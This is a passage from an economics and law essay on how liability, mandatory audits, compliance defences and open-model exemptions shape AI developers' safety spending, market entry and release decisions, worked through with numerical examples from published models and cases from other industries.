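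This result depends on the attacker's reaction. While only the bank has the model, stronger incentives can work without triggering that reaction, so a longer period of early access justifies at least as much liability as a shorter one. In Gans's main case, where the bank starts with few flaws, full liability is best if the period is long enough. But waiting deprives everyone else of the model. If wider access is valuable enough, a shorter wait with less liability can be better, and in some cases immediate release is best. In other cases, it is best to withhold the model altogether.

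Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave selected firms access to its model Mythos Preview to protect their own and open-source software, while other firms and independent researchers had no access. Independent evaluators had found the model far better at finding and exploiting flaws than the strongest public models. Guerreiro and colleagues present the project as an example of beta testing, intended to generate information about risk. The same limited release could serve both defense and testing, but defenders may need more time to repair the flaws they find than a trial needs to reveal enough about risk.

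In Gans's model, liability falls on the bank, a user of AI, so the case for partial liability does not carry over directly to developers. An open-weight publisher could still give defenders early access, but only before publishing the weights, because publication would give attackers the model too.

### Damages above the actual harm

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2026) study products that operate partly on their own and can injure third parties, such as self-driving vehicles, an example from a 2024 version of the paper. In their model, both the AI and its human user can cause ordinary accidents, and the AI also creates a small risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for in full. The model covers how much autonomy the product has and how much research goes into making it safer.

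Chen and Hua find that setting damages above the actual harm for ordinary AI accidents can raise welfare by reducing excessive autonomy, even if it also discourages research. In their analysis, these higher damages can partly replace the damages that nobody could collect after a disaster, whereas Schmitz wanted higher damages to make up for victims who do not sue.

Raising damages for ordinary accidents gives a company a reason to fund research that prevents disasters only if the research also reduces ordinary accidents. Suppose a company's product causes expected harm of $10 million a year from ordinary accidents and $5 million a year from disasters, and the company would pay nothing for the disasters. If courts increase damages for ordinary accidents by half, the company expects to pay $15 million a year. Research that reduced both risks by 10% would then save the company and society the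 same amount, $1.5 million a year. But research that halved the risk of disaster without reducing ordinary accidents would save society $2.5 million a year and the company nothing.

Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right level of autonomy and the right amount of research if the research is balanced, meaning that it reduces the AI's risks generally. If the research targets extreme risks, liability cannot do this, and regulation that limits those risks can perform better. For a large lab, this supports using liability for everyday harm and required standards for catastrophes. Higher damages would not influence a small publisher that could not pay ordinary ones.

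### Rich and poor developers with free entry

No published model appears to combine rich and poor developers, both policy tools, and free entry. Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer, and Gans models one bank and one attacker. Figueroa and colleagues model competition and find that each firm investigates less than a monopolist would, although total investigation may rise. They do not study differences in wealth. Schmitz includes rich and poor parties and both tools, but no party in his model leaves the market.

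A model that combined these features could start from the formulas already introduced. Let *v* be what a release is worth to its developer, *s* the required standard and *a* the cost of an audit. The developer would choose care *x* of at least *s* and release the model only if

*v > x + a + p(x)·q·min(h, y)*.

The release would benefit society only if its total value *V*, including its value to users who pay nothing, exceeded *x + a + p(x)h*. Because the two conditions differ, developers might leave when their release would benefit society, or stay when it would not. The model would need to specify how *v*, *V*, *h* and *y* vary together, because the results would depend heavily on whether poor developers' models were both valuable and harmless or neither.

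It would also need to let developers choose between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Publishing would lower the chance of a lawsuit, *q*, and stop the developer from correcting the model later, but it might raise *V*. The value of each release would also have to depend on which other models were available. A new entrant takes revenue from existing developers, and when a developer leaves the market, its users may switch to a safer model, a more dangerous one or a copy of the one it withdrew.

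## Who enters, who leaves and who releases open weights

Liability and audits affect which firms find it worthwhile to compete. Liability tends to favour small, poorly funded firms, because they can escape large claims through bankruptcy and so pay less for each unit of risky business. Audits tend to favour large firms, because an audit costs about the same whatever the firm's size.

### Why liability can favour small firms

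In Van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, firms of any size can enter a hazardous industry. Each firm operates one or more identical units of equipment, each with the same risk of an accident. A firm pays for the harm it causes up to the value of its assets, and goes bankrupt if the harm exceeds them.

Suppose each unit costs $1 million and has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of harm. A firm with 200 units has an accident every five years on average and can pay for the harm in full, so its expected liability is $20 million a year, or $100,000 per unit. A firm with one unit can lose only its $1 million, so its expected liability is $1,000 a year. Two hundred of these small firms have as many accidents in total as the large firm, but they pay only $1 million per accident and can therefore charge less. If large firms have no offsetting advantage, only firms of the smallest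 possible size survive in the model once the law imposes liability.

Large firms can overcome this handicap if they are much better at preventing accidents. Let *k* be the number of units a firm operates and *r* the accident rate per unit at a given level of safety spending per unit. Liability is certain to favour large firms if

(∂*r*/∂*k*)(*k*/*r*) ≤ −1,

which means, roughly, that doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit. A growing firm then has no more accidents in total than before, and it spreads the cost of each over more units. In the example, the 200-unit firm would need an accident rate of 0.0005% per unit. Its expected cost would be $500 per unit, half that of the tiny firm.

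Van ’t Veld and colleagues prove that liability raises welfare whenever it shifts an industry towards larger firms, as long as the industry stays competitive. Their "no regret" condition guarantees this result however large the accidents are. If the condition fails, liability may still help, but a slight increase in the harm from accidents can suddenly give small firms the advantage. Society could then be worse off than with no liability.

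The evidence on whether real industries meet the condition is inconclusive. In 1994, US workplaces with 50 to 249 workers had 9.9 nonfatal injuries per 100 workers, while those with 1,000 or more had 8.2 and those with 10 or fewer had 3.3. The largest difference that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite is in primary metals, where workplaces with 50 to 99 employees had almost 20 times the injury rate of those with at least 2,500, but the condition would require about 25 times. These figures don't show what each firm spent on safety, and injuries to workers are only a rough guide to the harm a firm might do to strangers.

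A large AI lab that hosts its model may come closer to meeting the condition than a factory does, because one filter can screen every request and a monitoring team that spots a new attack can block it for all users. An open-weight publisher can also spread the cost of testing over many users, but it can't protect them from attacks discovered after release. Nobody seems to have measured how the harm per user changes as a lab grows.

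Tiny firms could not replace the large labs in training the most capable models, because it is too expensive. They could more easily take over risky specialised work, such as adapting a model for a particular use. A large lab might even create a thinly funded company to do such work.

### Evidence from tankers and hazardous industries

Oil shipping is a well-known example of firms restructuring to avoid liability. A company that owns one ship can lose only that ship. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills, but most of this period came before the Act, and two figures cannot show whether the share jumped in 1990 or had been rising all along for other reasons.

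Companies' behaviour in 1990 is better evidence of their motives. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil during the voyage, along with the liability risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

Oil companies did not always shift their risks to others, though. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) reports that the industry contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 increased liability. The paper argues that a contractor with few assets takes too little care, and the resulting accidents can create new liability costs that outweigh the savings from hiring it. Using such a contractor therefore saves money only if most of the claims stay with the contractor.

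Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for similar behaviour across the US economy. Occupational diseases can appear many years after exposure, which gives a firm time to reorganise before anyone sues. They argue that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave firms a reason to move hazardous tasks into separate companies. They measured how hazardous an industry was by how often its workers were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. In their regression, small firms entered the more hazardous industries at higher rates between 1967 and 1980, and the association was strong.

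Barney, Edwards and Ringleb used the same data in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* and found that firms exposed to such claims were less likely to carry out successive stages of production in-house. This supports the idea that large firms were handing dangerous work to others, but it is not independent evidence.

Small firms might also enter for reasons other than evading liability. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) models an industry in which every firm can pay its damages in full. Stricter liability can still attract new firms if it falls most heavily on harm that rises steeply with a firm's output. In Hamilton's example, part of the harm from an accident is fixed and part grows with the square of output. If firms' liability for the second part quadruples, each firm halves its output and new firms enter. This entry is efficient because all the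 firms still pay for the harm they do. Ringleb and Wiggins's result is therefore consistent with firms evading liability, but does not prove that they were.

Comparisons between states are similarly ambiguous. Alberini and Austin found that states with strict liability tended to have more small manufacturing firms. Strict liability may have increased their number, or states with many small firms may have had more spills and so adopted stricter laws.

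### Why audit costs favour larger firms

The costs of complying with safety rules can push small firms out. An analysis published by the Cato Institute, using data from the 1970s, found that environmental regulation reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, is a closer parallel to an AI audit law. It requires US public companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal controls over financial reporting. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, and Congress later exempted most of them permanently.

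Some companies apparently stayed small to avoid the audit. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, a 2009 paper by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, found that companies below the limit invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. These companies also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can hold down a share price.

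In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. They used a method called bunching, which looks for an unusually large number of companies just below the size limits in several of these rules. More crowding below a limit implies that companies will give up more to avoid the rules above it. The rules discouraged private companies from going public more than they drove public companies off the stock market, and they explained only a small part of the decline in the number of public companies.

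If AI developers behave similarly, audits will deter more developers from entering than they drive out. But this may not hold for volunteers who publish models for free. They can stop at any time, while a public company has revenue and shareholders who want it to stay in business.

Suppose each firm in the earlier example of accident-prone equipment must also pay $200,000 a year for an audit that has no effect on the accident rate. The one-unit firm now pays $201,000 per unit for accidents and audits, so it can no longer compete with the 200-unit firm, which pays $101,000. But a 14-unit firm pays only about $28,000 per unit, half for accidents and half for the audit, which is the lowest cost for any size of firm. That firm has just $14 million to pay for a $100 million accident. The cost of the audit has eliminated the smallest firms, but the industry still cannot pay for the harm it does.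 A fixed cost alone will not make liability work, so the audit must enforce a useful safety standard.

### When a rich supplier withdraws

Liability can also hurt small firms by driving away the rich companies that supply them. In the 1980s, Vitek, a small American company, made jaw implants using Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed in many patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. Courts mostly sided with DuPont, but defending the lawsuits cost far more than the sales had earned. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

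*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices, while patenting of the polymers showed no significant change. The polymer suppliers had many other customers, so losing the implant market mattered little to them. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection from lawsuits.

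A rich company that publishes model weights is in a similar position to DuPont. It may earn nothing from a small firm that adapts its model, but if the small firm cannot pay for the harm it does, victims will have reason to sue the publisher. The publisher can avoid this risk by selling access to a hosted model instead. Small firms that depend on its weights would then have to find another supplier, pay for access or close.

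The comparison has limits. Implant makers could not copy Teflon, but people can keep copying and using weights that a publisher has already released, so the main loss would be future models. Patents are also an imperfect measure of welfare, since some of the abandoned implants might have injured patients.

### Rules that apply only to downstream companies

Many AI products come from more than one firm. For example, a medical software company might adapt a large lab's general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this relationship in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The developer first invests in safety, and the downstream company can then add more. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

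In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to safety and the product reaches 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the downstream company to reach safety of 0.49. If the developer adds nothing, the downstream company must provide all 0.49 itself, at a cost of 0.2401. It receives 0.245 in revenue, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing, so it is better off than before. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

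By the same arithmetic, a requirement of 0.40 would reduce final safety to 0.40. A requirement below 0.375 would not reduce safety, because the developer would earn more by continuing to invest. In the paper's own example, the firms also renegotiate the revenue split to maximise their combined profit. The developer then takes almost 90% of the revenue, and the downstream company makes no profit.

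Laufer and colleagues prove that some requirement will backfire in this way whenever the two firms share revenue and have costs of this form. They also show that regulating both firms can help. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Without the law, neither firm could rely on the other to make the extra investment.

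In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule for downstream companies to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. He adds that the model does not show whether governments should use audits, liability or some other tool. The model assumes that firms comply with the rules and that customers will pay for more safety, and it leaves out harm to other people. It is therefore better evidence of how a rule could backfire than of how often this happens.

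In the economic model, a publisher that gives its weights away receives no share of the revenue, so it has no financial reason to invest in safety. A rule for downstream companies therefore can't lead it to invest less. But if a rule required the publisher itself to invest, it would make a loss and withdraw, and the downstream company would lose the AI model. Requirements for both firms can therefore make a partnership between two commercial companies safer but end one that depends on a free AI model, unless the publisher has other reasons to continue.

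### Exemptions for open models

Some laws exempt open models, which can reverse the effect of an audit on open release. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer chooses how open its model will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A more open model is cheaper for other companies to adapt and saves its developer hosting costs. But the developer loses access fees, and indirect benefits such as a better reputation only partly replace them. If the model is less open than the law's threshold, the developer also pays a regulatory cost, which could include the cost of an audit.

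In the paper's model, unregulated developers tend to keep strong AI models closed and open up weak ones. Suppose a developer receives half the revenue if its AI model is fully closed, and gains reputation worth half the revenue if it is fully open. Hosting costs a tenth of revenue. Under the paper's formulas, a weak AI model with a starting performance of 0.1 earns its developer 0.18 if fully open and 0.04 if almost completely closed. A strong one with a starting performance of 1 earns 0.40 if almost completely closed and 0.03 if half open, but loses 0.28 if fully open.

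An exemption for models that are at least half open would not affect the weak model, because its developer would publish it anyway. The strong model's developer would open it halfway if regulation cost more than 0.37. If the exemption required full openness, this developer would keep the model closed at regulatory costs up to 0.40 and withdraw it at higher costs.

Qiu and colleagues find that a model's starting performance determines whether a higher regulatory cost or a different threshold will change how its developer releases it. This matters for safety because an exemption may have its greatest effect on strong models, which are often the ones most worth auditing. A lab could avoid an audit by releasing a model's weights openly, which nobody can reverse. The paper's economic model does not include the harm that might follow, so it cannot show how generous an exemption should be.

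### When a small publisher's exit is a loss

Whether society gains when a small open-weight publisher stops releasing a model depends on what replaces it. Let *B* be the model's benefits to users, *H* its expected harm and *x* the publisher's spending on care. After it leaves, a share *n* of the benefits and a share *m* of the harm continue through other models or copies. Let *R* be the value of any outside research and competition that disappears. The change in welfare is then

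*x* + (1 − *m*)*H* − (1 − *n*)*B* − *R*.

A hypothetical release brings users $1.5 million in benefits and causes $2 million in expected harm. Its publisher spends $50,000 on precautions, and the release supports research and competition worth another $200,000. The expected harm exceeds the total benefits, so withdrawing the release might seem clearly better.

| What happens after the publisher leaves | Harm that continues | Benefits that continue | Research and competition lost | Change in welfare |
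|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces the model | 0% | 0% | $200,000 | +$350,000 |
| Most users switch to a safer hosted model | 10% | 80% | $200,000 | +$1,350,000 |
| Copies and similar open models remain | 90% | 50% | $200,000 | −$700,000 |
| The publisher moves abroad and stops testing | 120% | 100% | $0 | −$350,000 |

The third case is a loss because harmful users find replacements more easily than legitimate users do. A criminal can use an unofficial copy, while a hospital may refuse to rely on a model that nobody maintains. Most small publishers' models probably do much less harm than this one. If the expected harm were only $100,000 and nothing replaced the model, withdrawing it would cost society $1.55 million.

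An open model's value to research depends on which other open models remain. Losing one of a hundred similar versions of the same model would hardly affect researchers, but losing the only powerful model they could examine in detail might set back work that makes other models safer.

A free model limits what large labs can charge. If it disappears and a lab raises its price, the extra money customers pay is a transfer to the lab, not a loss of welfare. Welfare falls because some customers stop using AI at the higher price. The lab's higher profits might make it more careful, since it would have more to lose in court. But van ’t Veld and colleagues prove that, in their model, a firm with market power always either charges too much or takes too little care.

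Relocation abroad could undo much of the benefit of a national law. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. Some weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and it later made the model's weights public, Fast Company Middle East reported. The order may not have affected Moonshot's decision, but users who lost access to the American models could soon download a Chinese one.

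A small publisher that moved only its files to a foreign website might not escape the law, since a court or regulator could still reach its members at home. Volunteers with jobs and families may be more likely to stop publishing than to emigrate. If a publisher would otherwise leave and stop testing, as in the table's last case, the public would do better to pay for a $200,000 audit that kept it at home, even if the audit itself prevented no harm.

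## How an audit changes a later lawsuit

The economic models discussed so far mostly treat the chance of a lawsuit, *q*, as fixed, but an audit can change it. An auditor's report may give victims the evidence they need to win, which raises *q*. But the law may protect a developer that passed its audit, which lowers *q*, perhaps to zero. Developers will anticipate both effects and adjust their behaviour before anyone is hurt.

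### What a victim can learn from an audit

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence has to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the injury, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, describes developers' access to training data, design choices and test results as "functionally exclusive".

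An audit report could supply some of the missing evidence. If it recorded that a model wrote convincing phishing emails for testers, and that managers knew this before release, the developer could hardly argue that nobody foresaw such misuse. The report might also partly make up for the lack of an expert witness. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* explains that victims may struggle to find one because many outside specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or need their cooperation to test the next model.

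Strong evidence of carelessness can also make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Evidence that a developer ignored a warning could therefore help a victim prove both carelessness and causation.

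An audit helps a plaintiff less when nobody can tell which model a criminal used. In the earlier example of a rich company's open-weight model, three obstacles reduced *q* to one in eight. If an audit report removed one of them by proving that the misuse was foreseeable, *q* would double to one in four. The company would then expect to pay $2.5 million each time the model did $10 million of harm, which is still too little to justify $300,000 of testing under either liability rule. A lab that hosts its model has logs that may connect the model to the crime, so an audit report is more dangerous to that lab in court.

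### The temptation not to look

Ramakrishnan worries that developers will investigate less because of what their records could reveal. Test results can help victims prove causation. They can also show that the company knew about a danger, which may lead a court to award punitive damages (meant to punish the defendant) as well as compensation. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test and report.

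Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this problem, because victims would still have to prove causation. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could even encourage riskier releases. Publishing a model's weights leaves victims with less evidence than hosting the model does, which gives a developer a selfish reason to publish. Under negligence, a court can hold that choice against a developer that had no good reason for it, which it would not do under strict liability.

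Records can also help a developer. The complaint in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. OpenAI responds that the model passed thorough testing and cites its published scorecard. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to record their test results because those results are a crucial defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues similarly argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good governance records could significantly reduce an operator's exposure.

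This advice is sound for a developer that has tested its model and fixed the flaws it found. But when a developer decides whether to test, it doesn't yet know what it will find, and some flaws may be very expensive to fix.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, model this decision for a polluter. The firm must pay to find out what harm it is doing before it can decide whether to stop, and investigating makes the authorities more likely to find out too. The same reasoning applies to an AI lab. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that will do $10 million of harm. Finding it would cost $2 million and repairing it another $1 million, so society would gain $7 million if the lab did both. If the lab investigates but leaves the flaw in place, its records give victims an 80% chance of winning in court. If it doesn't investigate, their chance is 20%. The lab therefore chooses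 not to investigate, because it would pay $3 million to find and repair the flaw but expects to pay only $2 million in damages if it never looks.

Higher damages alone don't correct this. If damages were $12.5 million, a lab that had found the flaw would expect to pay $10 million, which equals the harm, so it would make the right decision about repairs. But a lab that hadn't investigated would expect to pay only $2.5 million, and still wouldn't investigate. Damages of $50 million would make it investigate, but would also make the incentive to repair too strong. Once it had found the flaw, it would expect to pay $40 million for leaving it in place, so it would be willing to spend up to four times the harm on removing it.

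Another reason strict liability discourages investigation is that a lab might find a flaw that would cost more to fix than the harm it causes, leave it in place, and then face a greater risk of paying for that harm. A negligence rule removes this fear because a court would not blame the lab for leaving such a flaw, but the lab still benefits from not knowing about flaws that are worth fixing.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the penalty depend on whether the firm investigated. In the example, damages would be $12.5 million for a lab that had looked and $50 million for one that hadn't. Expected damages for an unrepaired flaw would be $10 million either way, so the lab would spend the $3 million to find and repair it. But regulators often can't tell how hard a firm looked.

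Ramakrishnan suggests a version for AI that would be easier to apply. If a developer wrongfully injured someone and had not hired competent, independent investigators to examine that kind of risk, a court could award extra damages. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable. These measures might influence a large lab, but not a judgment-proof publisher.

### Confidential audits in US environmental law

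Many American states tried to encourage firms to investigate themselves by keeping the results out of court. The Coors Brewing Company had shown why firms might want this protection. While reviewing its brewery in Golden, Colorado, it discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the problem, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

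*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) lists 25 states that had passed laws keeping environmental self-audits confidential by August 2001. Twenty of these states also offered some immunity from penalties, and Rhode Island offered immunity without confidentiality. The EPA considered the broadest of these laws excessive and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them.

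The EPA preferred to reduce fines for firms that audit themselves. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, a firm can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if it finds the violation through systematic self-auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it within 60 days. The firm may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

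Pfaff and Sanchirico examined 137 cases under this policy from 1994 to 1999, which involved about 3,400 violations. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of these violations, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed that it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The fines proposed before any reduction were also lower in the self-audit cases, which suggests that the violations were less serious.

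This result is partly due to the policy's rules, which exclude violations that may cause serious harm. Firms may also have found worse problems and fixed them without disclosing them, in which case the figures would not include them. There is some evidence that federal and state audit policies improved compliance at hazardous-waste facilities, but the disclosures give little reason to think that lower fines lead firms to reveal their worst problems.

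Confidentiality also deprives victims of evidence. In the example of the hidden flaw, it might keep their chance of winning at 20% even after the lab investigated. The lab still wouldn't look, because ignorance would be cheaper than finding and repairing the flaw. If the lab already knew about the flaw, confidentiality would give it less reason to repair it. Confidentiality could encourage some investigations by removing the fear of discovering a flaw that isn't worth repairing, but it doesn't make ignorance more expensive.

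### What changes when the audit is mandatory

When an audit is mandatory, the developer no longer decides whether to look for flaws. In the example, the lab has to spend the $2 million, and the auditor finds the flaw. The lab can then repair it for $1 million or face an 80% chance of paying $10 million, so it makes the repair. The audit's evidence improves safety here because the developer can't avoid creating it.

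But an auditor examines only part of what a developer knows or could find out. The developer still decides whether to run tests that the law doesn't require, and its staff decide how frankly to speak to the auditor. An engineer who expects a lawyer to quote an email in court may make a phone call instead. A developer may also lobby for narrower audits, or ask its lawyers to direct sensitive investigations in the hope of keeping them confidential.

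*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies how record-keeping affects liability when an AI system acts as a doctor. A patient may become sicker because the AI made a mistake, because the patient ignored its advice, or because the disease got worse. If the records show which of these happened, the law can make the developer pay for the AI's mistakes. If they don't, holding the developer liable may also protect patients from the consequences of ignoring good advice.

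The developer can influence these records when it designs the AI, and may do so with future lawsuits in mind. It might, for instance, make the AI add a warning to every answer, which could look good in court without making patients safer. A law could require particular logs and have an auditor check that they are complete. This would work only for a hosted model, because an open-weight publisher has no such logs.

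Legislators also have to decide whether victims may see the audit. One compromise would be to give victims the test results but keep staff interviews confidential. Victims would learn what the developer knew about the model's abilities, and employees could speak more freely. Full confidentiality is harder to justify for a mandatory audit than for a voluntary one, because a developer worried about lawsuits can't cancel a mandatory audit. If the model's weights are public, an expert can test the model directly, so the most valuable part of the report may be its evidence of what the developer knew before release.

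### The argument for a compliance defence

A compliance defence removes or reduces the liability of a developer that met a required standard or passed an audit. Without a law creating such a defence, following accepted practice helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio. Tugboats commonly had none, but the court found the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

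Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that a compliance defence can raise welfare when courts make mistakes. Some firms in their model are safe and don't need extra precautions, while others are unsafe and do. After an accident, a court can see whether a firm took precautions but may misjudge whether it needed to. A safe firm that took none may therefore have to pay damages. Let *π* be its chance of an accident, *ε* the chance that a court wrongly blames it, and *D* the damages. It will operate only if its private gain exceeds

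*π·ε·D*.

This matters when the firm receives only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose a release is worth $3 million to society but only $150,000 to its developer, which could pay any likely damages. The release has a 2% chance of doing $50 million of harm, and extra precautions wouldn't help. If the harm occurs, there is a 20% chance that a court will wrongly blame the developer and award $50 million. The developer's expected liability is therefore $200,000, which is more than it would gain from the release. It abandons the release, even though the benefits to society exceed the expected harm by $2 million.

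A regulator could prevent this loss by examining the model first and protecting the developer from lawsuits if it finds the model safe. Full protection would be best if the regulator never mistook an unsafe model for a safe one. But suppose it sometimes does, and an unsafe model without precautions has a 10% chance of doing $50 million of harm, an expected harm of $5 million. Precautions costing $1 million would reduce the chance to 2%, but a developer with full protection has no financial reason to take them.

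Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that full protection is still best if the unsafe firm's activity is worth having even without precautions. In the example, it would be if the release were worth $8 million. If the release is worth only $3 million, the law should reduce damages for approved models but not eliminate them. With damages of $5 million, the safe developer would expect to pay $20,000 and would still go ahead. If courts correctly blamed the unsafe developer in 80% of cases, it would expect to pay $400,000, and would withdraw if it also stood to gain only $150,000.

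They suggest that full protection may be right for some medicines with very high social benefits, but not for cars or aeroplanes. Open-weight models may resemble those medicines in one respect, because their publishers often receive little of the benefit. But the model behind this suggestion leaves out firms that cannot pay damages, and lawsuits are much less likely to drive those firms away.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

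Firms in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model either take the required precautions or don't, so they cannot do more. A real lab can exceed the standard, but it would have much less reason to if compliance were a full defence to liability.

In the earlier illustration with rich and poor developers, the most dangerous rich developers spent $92.10 on care when facing both liability and a standard of $82.94. If meeting the standard protected them from all lawsuits, they would spend only $82.94, and the average social cost would rise from $95.23 to $96.69. Raising the standard to $86.12 would reduce that cost to $96.12.

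The loss is small because the regulator in that illustration knows the range of possible harms and can check all the care that developers take. It could be much larger if a lab knows about a danger that the standard doesn't cover. Suppose a $2 million monitoring team would reduce the chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1%. The team would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 million. A lab that expected to pay for the loss would hire the team, while a lab with a full compliance defence could save $2 million by not hiring it.

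This objection is particularly serious for hosted models, because protection based on a yearly audit could cover later changes that no auditor had examined. A compliance defence would lead a rich open-weight publisher to drop fewer useful precautions, because an auditor can check the main ones before release. It might also lead the publisher to release models whose benefits mostly go to other people. But if the auditor made a mistake, nobody could recall the model.

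A weaker defence would preserve some of the incentive. For example, a court could presume that a developer that passed its audit took reasonable care, but let victims prove otherwise. Or the law could withdraw protection from a developer that learned of a danger the auditor had missed and did nothing about it. Either rule would make the result of a lawsuit less predictable, which would weaken the benefit that Schwartzstein and Shleifer describe.

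### Medical devices, drugs and vaccines

US law treats medical devices and branded drugs differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protected a device manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed a patient to sue the maker of a branded drug for inadequate warnings, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress had expressly prohibited states from adding their own safety requirements for devices, but not for branded drugs.

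The contrast therefore came from differences in legislation and doesn't show which arrangement is safer. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, the right rule depends on a product's benefits and how often courts and regulators make mistakes. A very useful drug could deserve more protection than an ordinary device. The depth of the review also matters. The protection in *Riegel* applied to a device that had passed the FDA's full approval process, but in 1996 the Court had refused similar protection to a device cleared through a quicker comparison with an older product.

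The economists Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman argued in 2009 that exempting FDA-regulated products from liability could be efficient. Their argument is clearest where the FDA already requires more care than lawsuits would induce, because liability would then raise a firm's costs without making the product safer. That may be true of some medicines, which need long clinical trials before they can go on sale, but it is less likely to be true of AI while audit standards remain so unsettled.

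Vaccine manufacturers, for example, have a liability shield that comes with another source of compensation for injured people. Lawsuits had made vaccines much harder to produce and sell, so the federal government created a programme that pays claims through an administrative process. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports an estimate that 85% of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary injury lawsuits. By that estimate, the programme is a cheaper way to compensate people, but the figures don't show how the shield affected the care manufacturers took.

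### Ball's opt-in audit

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes giving AI developers a choice between the existing liability system and a new system of private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that joined and met its chosen body's standards would be protected from injury lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. It could still be sued for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or if its model escaped during testing and harmed someone.

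Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a criminal uses a phone to commit fraud, the victim can't sue the phone company. He also worries that victims will sue whichever company has the most money. The AI agent Manus, for example, came from a Chinese start-up and used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball expects Anthropic would have been the easiest target for an American lawsuit if Manus had injured someone, however small Anthropic's part in the harm.

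The telephone comparison is less convincing for a lab that can screen requests and close suspicious accounts. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this kind of protection are heavily regulated, whereas his audits would be voluntary. His concern about the richest defendant is stronger, because a lawsuit that makes the wrong company pay does little to improve safety.

A developer would join for the protection alone if the additional cost of care and audits were less than the misuse damages it expected to avoid. Suppose each developer below has a 10% chance each year of enabling $400 million of harm through misuse. Assume also that victims have a 50% chance of winning against a developer that hosts its model and a 12.5% chance against one that publishes its weights.

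| Developer | Expected damages avoided | Additional cost of joining | Joins for the shield alone? |
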